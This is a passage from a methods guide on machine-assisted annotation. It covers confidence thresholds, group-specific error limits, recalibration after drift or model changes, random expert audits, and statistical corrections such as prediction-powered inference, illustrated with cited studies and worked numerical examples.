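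Of the systems in the table, only the two official ones were tested in live production, as the cancer registries' systems were. The other studies compared accepted labels with reference labels that people had produced separately. No expert received the declined records in these studies, so they didn't measure reading time, reviewers' mistakes or the effect of a deferral message.

The trial-eligibility labels are the most reliable in the table, because a second annotator read every full article. The deprescribing labels are the weakest. The French figures measure only agreement with traditional coding, so any mistakes the network learned from that coding count as agreement.

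## Keeping errors in check across groups and over time

A threshold can keep the average error rate within its limit while the rate for one kind of file is far above it. Suppose an agency accepts 6,000 labels from a model over ten weeks. Of these, 5,400 come from ordinary reports, and 3% of them are wrong. The other 600 come from interviews held through an interpreter, and 15% of those are wrong. That makes 162 + 90 = 252 errors, or 4.2%, which passes a 5% limit even though the interview labels are a tenth of the total and contain more than a third of the errors.

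The overall error rate also depends on the mix of files. If interpreted interviews grow to a fifth of the accepted labels, the rate rises to 5.4% and exceeds the limit, even though the model is no worse at either kind of file.

### How a threshold can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading shortcut. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It then does poorly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some who haven't been diagnosed yet.

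On all five datasets, declining more cases raised average accuracy, but accuracy in the worst-served group rose less or fell. On one dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the next-worst group's to five times. On a dataset of face photographs, declining more cases lowered the worst group's accuracy.

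A strict confidence threshold can lower accuracy for a group when the model is often confident in its wrong labels for that group. Suppose a model labels 60 of a group's 100 files correctly, but is confident in only 25 of those labels and in about 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If the threshold accepts only the confident labels, accuracy falls from 60% to about 45%.

Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training classifiers to minimise error in whichever group was performing worst. Accuracy in that group then rose steadily as coverage fell. This method requires group labels during training, and most annotation teams use a model that somebody else trained. The classifiers were also small by current standards, but a language model that relies on mentions of an antidepressant could fail in the same way on people whose treatment does not show up in the toxicology report.

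Some groups also have more of their files declined. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups. For the families in the interpreted interviews, a declined file might mean a more careful reading or just a longer wait.

A team should look at coverage and selective risk together for each group. Equal coverage is not a good target by itself, because a random score would achieve it. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested different confidence scores on models that match images with text. On one image collection, switching scores raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

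### A separate limit for each group

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for each group as follows:

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all files at the top, subject areas below and difficulty levels at the bottom.
2. Drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration records, and divide $\delta$, the tolerated chance of being misled, equally among the rest.
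3. Starting at the bottom, find the most lenient threshold at which the binomial upper bound on each group's error rate is within the limit. Some groups may have no such threshold.
4. Before moving up a level, remove the records that the lower thresholds accepted, because the higher threshold will only be applied to what remains.
5. For a new file, try the threshold of its smallest group first, then those of the larger groups that contain it. Decline the file if it passes none of them.

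They tested this on school science questions with a 10% error limit, and repeated each test on 500 random splits of the data:

| Model | Thresholds | Coverage | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One for all questions | 85% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | One per group | 48% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One for all questions | 70% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One per group | 48% | 0% |

Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made the single threshold strict enough to match coverage, it protected the worst group about equally well. Their groups were bands of the model's confidence, so raising a single threshold has much the same effect as declining to label the hard band. I don't expect this to hold for groups in which the model is confidently wrong, such as the one in the face photographs.

 

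The mix of question difficulty also mattered. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of splits for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate thresholds for each difficulty level never exceeded it. On a harder set of questions, however, the full method accepted none of Qwen's answers, and Llama's worst group stayed 1.4 points over the limit.

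Separate limits also require more labelled records. With four groups, a 5% limit and 90% confidence overall, each group needs at least 72 accepted records without an error, compared with 45 for a single test. The overall error rate needs no separate test because it is a weighted average of the group rates. If the threshold accepts 60% of records, a team can draw 120 from each group, or 480 in all. A simple random sample would need about 1,200 records to include enough from a group that makes up a tenth of the total. If a group is too small to supply 120 records, people should label it.

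### Rare labels

The files that deserve a rare label are also a group, but nobody knows which files belong to it until an expert has read them. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how abstention can neglect such a group. Its classifiers sorted 5,909 images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal, and declined to label those with the most uncertain predictions.

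| | Full coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.852 |
| Specificity (share of normal images recognised) | 0.845 | 0.985 |
| Sensitivity (share of abnormal images found) | 0.461 | 0.611 |

Most of the gain came from confident, correct "normal" labels. The published rates imply that the system accepted about 1,480 images and mislabelled about 220 of them, including roughly 205 abnormal images labelled normal. It declined to label nearly four fifths of the abnormal images, so skipping the expert review would have lost most of them.

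Abnormal images made up about 42% of this test, so missing them noticeably lowered the accuracy figure. Misses would barely lower it for a rare label. Suppose a system with the same sensitivity and specificity accepts 10,000 labels on school problems, and 140 of those files truly record a school problem. It misses about 54 of the 140 (39%) and raises about 148 false alarms, yet its overall error rate is 2% and its "No" labels are 99.4% correct.

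Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues suggest choosing coverage so that sensitivity stays above a set minimum. To show with 90% confidence that the system misses at most 5% of true cases, a team needs at least 45 of them. For a rare label that applies to 1.4% of files, a random sample would need about 3,200 files to contain that many. The team can use known cases from its archive instead, but this will overestimate sensitivity if past abstractors overlooked the difficult ones.

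### What changes after calibration

The one-time guarantees hold only while the files, the codebook and the model stay the same. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) makes this objection to thresholds that a team computes once and uses indefinitely.

The style of records can change, as when a police department introduces a new form or a hospital starts dictating its notes. In the endoscopy study, classifiers trained and tested on a random mix of images had an AUROC of 0.994. The AUROC fell to 0.723 when they were trained on images of one resolution and tested on the others, though part of the drop probably came from having only 837 images for training and validation. Rescaling the confidence scores using labelled images of the new resolutions cut the calibration error from 0.172 to about 0.04 but, as expected, did not improve the ranking.

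If CDC revised its codebook so that a psychiatric drug in a toxicology report was enough for a "Yes", a model with the old instructions would keep entering "No" with the same confidence as before. The calibration labels would also be out of date, and experts would have to relabel every record that the new rule might affect.

An abstention threshold may need recalibrating when the prompt or model version changes. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning but kept the same threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%. Recalibrating brought it back to 7%, but coverage was then 36%.

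Changing the model version can be just as disruptive. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. With the same papers and prompt, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier version of Claude Opus to a later one, and by 53 points between two Gemini models. On a smaller set of papers, the two Opus versions produced similar rankings (correlation 0.73), but their acceptance shares differed by 44 points. A new version can therefore still rank papers usefully even though the old cut-off no longer works.

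Newer model versions don't always agree more with human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on essay scoring, and agreement with human raters clearly changed in four. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6.

Some detectors look for changes in the incoming files without using expert labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) cites evidence that such detectors can fail silently or raise too many alarms. They would also miss a revised codebook, because revising it does not change the files.

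### CARED: recalibrating with random audits

Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, developed a method called CARED for data that keep changing. They designed it for pathologists who label cells on microscope slides, where the mix and appearance of cells vary from one region to the next. It starts from one fully labelled batch and handles each later batch of about 500 cells like this:

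1. For each cell type, collect recently audited cells that experts identified as that type, and look up the scores the model gave to the correct type. Set a cut-off at the 10th percentile, so that about 90% of those cells would pass.
2. Give each new cell a prediction set, which contains every type whose score reaches its cut-off.
3. Draw 10% of the batch at random for expert review, whatever the scores.
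4. Among the other cells, accept the model's label if the set contains only one type. If the set is empty, accept the type with the highest score. If it contains several types, leave the cell for the pathologist, with the set as a shortlist.
5. Use the audited cells to adjust the percentile for each type before the next batch.

The adjustment for type $k$ is

$$\alpha_{k,\text{new}} = \alpha_k + \gamma_k\,(\alpha\, n_k - m_k)$$

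Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_k$ is the current percentile, $\gamma_k$ is a step size, $n_k$ is the number of audited cells of type $k$, and $m_k$ is the number whose prediction set left out the correct type. Suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 0.01, and the audit includes 20 cells of one type. Two omissions would match the target. If there are five, the percentile falls from 0.10 to 0.07. This lowers the cut-off, so more sets include this type and fewer cells get an automatic label.

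This correction requires no assumptions about how the data change. If the percentile falls below zero, every set includes the type, so omissions stop. If it rises above one, no set includes the type, and every cell of that type counts as an omission. The long-run rate of omissions must therefore approach the target. Every wrong automatic label comes from a set that omitted the correct type, so the rate of wrong labels is at most the rate of omissions. Because the audit is random, the result also applies to cells that no expert saw.

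Zhang and colleagues tested CARED on slides from the pancreas, lung and ovary, with more than 300,000 cells in all. They used labels derived from gene activity in place of an expert's answers. Cumulative errors stayed within or close to the 10% target, and up to 70% of lung cells needed no review. The method left almost all endocrine cells in the pancreas to the pathologist, because they make up only 2% of the cells there and the model labels them poorly.

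They also compared CARED with calibrating once on ten random regions of the pancreas slide. Over 200 repetitions, the one-time method's final error rates spread widely around 10%, while CARED's stayed close to that level. A smaller test used 1,374 labels from a real annotator, in the order they were made. Errors again stayed near the target, but the audit contained only about 137 cells.

The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so error rates can still be high for some batches. For example, eighty batches with 5% errors and twenty with 30% average 10%. The guarantee also measures errors as a share of all unaudited cells, not just those with accepted labels. If 90 of every 100 cells are unaudited, a 10% error rate means 9 errors. When 70 of the 100 cells have automatic labels, 13% of those labels could be wrong, and when only 30 do, 30% could be.

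CARED would suit a yes/no variable, where a set containing both labels amounts to an abstention. It would adjust more slowly for rare labels. An agency that audits 100 files a week would see one or two true school problems, so the cut-off for "Yes" might take months to adjust.

### Reviewing everything below a moving threshold

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) limit the share of a model's errors that escape review. Experts review every label below a threshold and a random share of those above it, and the threshold moves each time they find an error. If the target is for 10% of errors to escape, experts spot-check 10% of the labels above the threshold, and the step size is 0.02, then an error found in a spot-check raises the threshold by 0.16, because it represents about ten errors above the threshold. An error found below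 the threshold lowers it by 0.002.

On GPT-4o's labels for political bias and for attitudes to climate change, the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the confidence score, but it does assume that the expert is always right. It is also weak when errors are rare. With the settings above, the guaranteed rate comes within five points of the target only after 1,200 model errors, which means 24,000 files for a model that errs on 5% of them. After the same 24,000 files, the guarantee of a variant that limits completed-dataset error is within 0.25 points of the target.

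### A monitoring routine

Neither method can show an agency that this month's labels are unusually bad. Detecting that requires a regular audit with fixed triggers. The agency that accepts 600 labels a week at a 3% error rate, with a 5% limit, could draw 50 accepted files a week at random, or 200 a month, and mix them into the ordinary review queue without the model's labels. The audit would fit if the agency left 70 readings a week free in its reviewers' schedule.

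The records to audit have to be drawn at random. In a simulation in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), audits that favoured unusual records gave biased feedback even before the data changed. Analysts can also use random audits to correct estimates, as in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

A second reader should settle every disagreement between the reviewer and the model, so that reviewers' mistakes and files with two correct readings don't count as model errors.

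The agency could recalibrate if it confirms 11 or more errors in a month's 200 files, and stop accepting labels if it confirms 16 or more. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching each trigger:

| True error rate | 11 or more errors | 16 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 7% | 83% | 33% |
| 10% | 99% | 86% |

A false alarm would cause an unnecessary recalibration about once every two years. The monthly count could still miss a slow rise, such as several consecutive months with nine or ten errors. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) catches this by adding up each month's errors above a fixed allowance and raising an alarm when the total gets too high. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels, which speeds up detection, though a poor predictor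 can slow detection down.

**Groups.** *KAISEN* (2026) describes an initial probe that applies CUSUM to separate groups of patients, because a model can become less fair while its overall performance looks stable. Only about 20 of the agency's 200 monthly audits would be interpreted interviews, which is too few to judge that group's error rate. Auditing another 40 would bring the number to 60. Six or more errors would then appear in about 90% of months if the true error rate were 15%, and in about 1% if it were 3%. The extra files should not count towards the overall trigger, since they would give the group too much weight. The agency should also track each group's coverage, which requires no extra audits. A sudden jump in coverage from 60% to 75% without a change of threshold is a reason to bring the next audit forward.

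**Model and prompt changes.** The agency should keep a fixed set of perhaps 300 files with trusted labels and never use it to improve the prompt. *OLAF* (2025), a guideline for annotation in software research, recommends rerunning the model on such a set whenever the version, prompt or settings change, then measuring how kappa and the distribution of labels change. Even small changes are worth checking, since *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the prompt or the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A project that uses a confidence threshold should also count the errors above it, because kappa can stay the same while the confidence scores shift. If a provider can update its model without notice, the agency should run this check every week. The fixed set can't reveal a change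 in the incoming files, so the agency still needs the random audit.

The agency should recalibrate whenever the model version, prompt or codebook changes, before it accepts any more labels. Salem and colleagues measured how many new labelled examples this takes when a threshold is moved to a different set of questions. With a 10% limit, Llama-3.1-8B could answer none of the questions after 25 examples, 28% after 50, 56% after 100, 68% after 250 and 70% after 500. A 5% limit would require roughly twice as many examples.

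After a stop, the agency accepts no labels from the model, so all 1,000 weekly reports go to reviewers who can manage 450 readings, and the backlog grows by at least 550 files a week. Reviewers read urgent reports first, then a random sample of about 500 files for recalibration, which takes a little over a week of their full time. The agency also has to decide what to do about the labels it has accepted since the last clean audit, of which there may be up to 2,400. It should start by rereading the files whose labels someone may still act on.

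## Using partly machine-labelled data in statistics

Once a project has labelled its files, analysts count the labels, compare regions or years, and fit regressions. Some labels come from a model, some from experts, and some may be missing because nobody read the files the model declined. An analyst who ignores these differences can reach a wrong answer even when nearly every label is right.

### Dropping the declined records

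Analysing only the records with an accepted label can bias an estimate, even though those labels are the most reliable. Suppose 20% of 10,000 records are positive, meaning that the right label is "Yes". The model accepts 80% of the negatives but only 40% of the positives, and every accepted label is right. The accepted records then include 6,400 negatives and 800 positives, so only about 11% of them are positive.

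| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Accepted | 800 | 6,400 | 11% |
| Declined | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |

Selective risk is zero, yet the estimated prevalence falls from 20% to 11%. Collecting more records won't correct this, because the model would decline the same share of the new positives. Dropping the declined records leaves the estimate unchanged only if the model accepts positives and negatives at the same rate. That is unlikely for a rare label. The endoscopy classifiers, for example, declined most of the abnormal images.

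Comparisons between groups can remain valid if acceptance depends only on the label. In the example, selection halves the odds of a "Yes". If it does so in every region, the odds ratio between any two regions stays the same. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes the odds ratio as a measure of association that doesn't depend on prevalence. Differences in percentage points still shrink. Regions with true rates of 20% and 10% would appear to have rates of 11% and 5%.

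If the model's acceptance rates differ between regions, the odds ratio is wrong too. Suppose abstractors in the second region write clearer notes, and the model accepts 80% of both positives and negatives there. The estimate for that region is then 10%, which is correct, but the estimate for the other region is 11% when its true rate is 20%.

### Forcing a label on every record

The analyst could instead use the model's label for every record, including those below the threshold. Suppose the model misses 860 of the 2,000 positives and wrongly labels 200 negatives "Yes". Its accuracy is 89.4%, but it labels only 1,340 records "Yes", so the estimated prevalence is 13.4%.

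The count is off by the difference between the number of misses and the number of false alarms. A model with 860 of each would be less accurate but would give the correct count. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the bias in a total.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, measured this bias using an open model, Flan-UL2, on a set of text-labelling tasks. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its estimate of the share of misleading texts was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. On toxicity, the model was 56.6% accurate and its estimate was off by 35 points. The model is old, but even with 90% accurate labels in a simulated regression, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

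Forced labels also distort comparisons between groups. If the model finds 57% of the positives and wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives in both groups, a true difference of 10 points in prevalence appears as about 5.5. If it finds 57% of the positives in one group and 80% in the other, with the same false-alarm rate, two groups with a true prevalence of 20% appear to have 13.4% and 18%. With 5,000 records in each group, this false difference would be clearly significant on an ordinary test.

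### Wrong conclusions from model-labelled text

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing positions than another's. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

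About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about 50% with the smallest. The 31% figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one in 26% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. A change in the p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion, and conclusions near the 0.05 cut-off were the least reliable. When the researchers compared the two estimates, the difference was significant in 58–66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, and chance could explain it in the rest.

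High accuracy lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, on essays by 11-year-olds, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between the risk and how well human annotators agreed, but this evidence is weak because they had removed ambiguous texts beforehand and only five tasks had a known agreement below 100%.

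Researchers have wide freedom to choose a model and prompt, and that choice can produce false positives. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, this happened for 70% of them. A team should therefore fix its model, prompt and threshold before looking at the result of interest, and should report every combination it tried.

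### Correcting the total with reviewed errors

If experts review some of the records, an analyst can estimate the model's net error and remove it. The estimate is the mean of the model's labels plus the mean of the errors that the experts found, each weighted by one over its record's chance of review:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat Y_i)$$

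Here $\hat Y_i$ is the model's label for record $i$ (1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No"), $Y_i$ is the expert's label, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that an expert reviews the record. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert reviewed it and 0 otherwise.

In the forced-label example, suppose experts read a random tenth of the 10,000 records. On average, they would find 86 misses and 20 false alarms. Each error found represents ten in the full set, so the correction adds 860 positives and removes 200. The estimate rises from 13.4% to 20%.

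The correction works no matter how biased the model is. If a record has a one-in-ten chance of review, it contributes ten times its error when it is reviewed and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution equals its error. Egami and colleagues prove that the same idea works for regression, provided every record has a known, nonzero chance of review.

A hard threshold breaks the second condition. Suppose the threshold accepts 7,200 of the 10,000 labels, including 300 misses and 60 false alarms. Experts read all 2,800 declined records and correct every error there. The estimated prevalence is 17.6%, which is 2.4 percentage points too low, because the accepted labels still contain 240 more misses than false alarms. The accepted records had no chance of review, so weighting the reviewed records cannot correct this error.

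An audit sample, in which experts also read a random tenth of the accepted records, fixes this. They would expect to find 30 misses and 6 false alarms, and giving each a weight of ten restores the missing 2.4 points. The declined records have a weight of one because experts read them all.

An agency that already audits its accepted labels can reuse the audit, but it has to track each file's weight. If it draws 200 of 2,400 accepted files a month, each has a weight of 12. If it also reads extra interpreted interviews, bringing the total to 60 of 240, each of those 60 has a weight of 4. Treating all the audited files alike would give the interviews three times their proper influence.

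The database must also keep each record's chance of review and, when an expert changes a label, the model's original label. Many databases store only the final label, so later analysts can't apply the statistical correction.

The corrected total can be no better than the experts' labels. If the experts tend to miss the same cases as the model, or see the model's answer and accept it, the estimate shares their bias. When a record supports both labels, the estimate depends on how these particular experts choose between them.

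Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the team decided in advance how many records to review. If the team keeps reviewing until the result looks convincing, the intervals can miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* offers intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops.

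### Prediction-powered inference

One general form of this correction is called prediction-powered inference. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues combine a small set of expert labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set. Their confidence intervals for means, quantiles and regression coefficients require no assumptions about the model, and they get narrower as the model gets more accurate. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) evaluated the method separately and found that it kept to its stated error rates, while treating predictions as real data did not. *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) addresses the same problem in public health, using causes of death that language models predict from interviews with relatives.

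Poor model labels can make the basic correction less precise than expert labels alone, because the errors add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this with a tuning parameter, $\lambda$, that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At 0 the estimate uses only the experts' labels, and at 1 it is the basic correction. The method uses the data to choose the value that gives the narrowest interval.

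Model labels improve an estimate more when the model is more accurate. With 100 expert labels, Egami and colleagues' corrected estimate for misinformation had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. Matching that with expert labels alone would take about 35 more of them. For toxicity, where the model was barely better than chance, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

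### Letting confidence guide the experts

A random review spends much of the experts' time on labels that are almost certainly right. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use the model's confidence to choose more useful records. Their method, confidence-driven inference, works as follows:

1. The model labels every text. A second prompt then asks how likely that label is to be right.
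2. Experts label a first batch. A small program learns from it how the model's error varies with its stated confidence.
3. Each remaining text gets a chance of review in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error. For a yes/no label, the squared error is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its expected value is the chance of a wrong label.
4. Experts label the texts drawn in this way, and the program updates its predictions after every 50 or 100 labels.
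5. The analyst computes the weighted estimate and its confidence interval, with $\lambda$ set to make the interval as narrow as possible.

For a mean, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lambda\hat Y_i + (Y_i-\lambda\hat Y_i)\,\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Using the square root of the chance of error, rather than the chance itself, sends more of the confidently labelled texts to experts. If the chance of error is 36% for one text and 4% for another, the first is three times as likely to go to an expert, not nine times.

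Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 5,480 online requests labelled for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles labelled for political bias. They estimated five quantities. The first two were the effects on politeness of hedges, such as "perhaps", and of first-person plurals, such as "we". The third was the link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is a serious concern. The last two were the shares of left- and right-leaning articles.

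They measured the benefit as a gain in effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give an equally precise estimate without a model. With 500 expert labels, a 30% gain makes the estimate as precise as one from 650 expert labels alone. The last column shows how often a 90% interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random review with $\lambda = 1$ | GPT-4o alone: intervals containing the human value |
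|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedges | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Words like "proven" | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Left-leaning share | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Right-leaning share | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The intervals from the confidence-driven method contained the value calculated from human labels in 91–97% of trials. GPT-4o alone did worst on the headlines, even though its labels matched the human ones most closely there (a kappa of 0.57). Its labels suggested that words like "proven" made agreement more likely, while the human labels showed the opposite.

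It is less clear how much of the gain comes from confidence. The comparison method differed both in reviewing texts at random and in giving full weight to the model's labels. When Gligorić and colleagues added noise to the confidence scores for the headlines until they barely separated right labels from wrong ones, the gain fell only from 43% to 41%. The tuning of $\lambda$ probably accounts for most of that gain. The 43% is also well below the 103% in their main results for the same task and number of expert labels. For the two politeness effects, the method favours texts with the most influence on the estimate, which may explain much of the 319%.

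Later work supports doubts about uncertainty-guided review. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran an earlier method of this kind on a post-election survey. Random review gave slightly narrower intervals than the usual half-and-half mix of random and uncertainty-guided review. On three other datasets, random review did about as well or better. Baumann and colleagues also found that how records were chosen for expert review made little difference.

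Guided review is risky when the model is confidently wrong. If an expert happens to review a wrong label that had only a 1% chance of review, that error counts as a hundred and can swing the whole estimate. Mixing in some random review limits the damage by raising the lowest chances of review. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a version that shifts towards random review when the confidence scores are poor.

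Guided review may be more useful when a variable's value depends on who is judging. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) presents a method that directs human labelling to the demographic groups whose judgements the model predicts worst, then estimates each group's average separately. This preserves differences between groups that a single corrected estimate would hide.

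Corrections can also make real differences harder to detect. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, mixing expert and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30–38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 expert labels, but it missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected intervals are too narrow and overstate certainty.

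On average, 1,000 expert labels used alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included model labels. This seems to conflict with Gligorić and colleagues' guarantee that adding model labels never makes the estimate less precise, but that guarantee is for large samples, and many of the labels in Baumann and colleagues' tests were rare. Their software sometimes became unstable and had to fall back on the expert labels alone. A team with a rare label and a small review sample should therefore not expect the model to help much.

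### Individual labels or an unbiased total

Correcting a total doesn't correct the individual records. Egami and colleagues replace each label with a corrected value before they run a regression. If a record has a one-in-ten chance of expert review, a miss that the expert finds gets a value of 10, and a false alarm gets −9. These values average out correctly over the dataset, but a caseworker couldn't learn anything about a particular family from either one.

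A dataset needs accurate individual labels if someone will act on a record, link it to other records about the same person, or use the labels to pick cases for closer study. PAC labelling suits these uses because it limits the share of wrong labels. An unbiased total is enough for estimating a prevalence, a trend or a regression.

This difference affects which records experts should read. In the example with 10,000 records, the model's labels are wrong on 5% of the accepted records and 25% of the declined ones. The table compares ways to use the experts' time, assuming the experts make no mistakes. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and true prevalence.

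| Records that experts read | Estimated prevalence | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,800 declined | 2.4 points too low | 3.6% |
| All 2,800 declined and 720 accepted | Unbiased, standard error 0.57 points | 3.2% |
| 3,520 at random, without the model | Unbiased, standard error 0.54 points | 65% have no label |
| 3,520 at random, with the correction | Unbiased, standard error 0.44 points | 6.9% |
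| 1,624 declined and 1,896 accepted, with the correction | Unbiased, standard error 0.39 points | 5.6% |

If the goal is only to estimate prevalence, having experts read every declined record is a poor use of their time. Even with the audit, it gives a slightly less precise estimate than having them label 3,520 random records without using the model. The allocation in the last row follows the square-root rule and gives the most precise estimate, even though experts read more accepted records than declined ones.

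The second row is best for someone who needs the individual labels, because it leaves the fewest errors. A health department that only publishes yearly rates of depressed mood could do without a hard threshold and give every file some chance of review. A child-protection agency needs the threshold for its decisions about families, and it can use its audit to correct its annual statistics.
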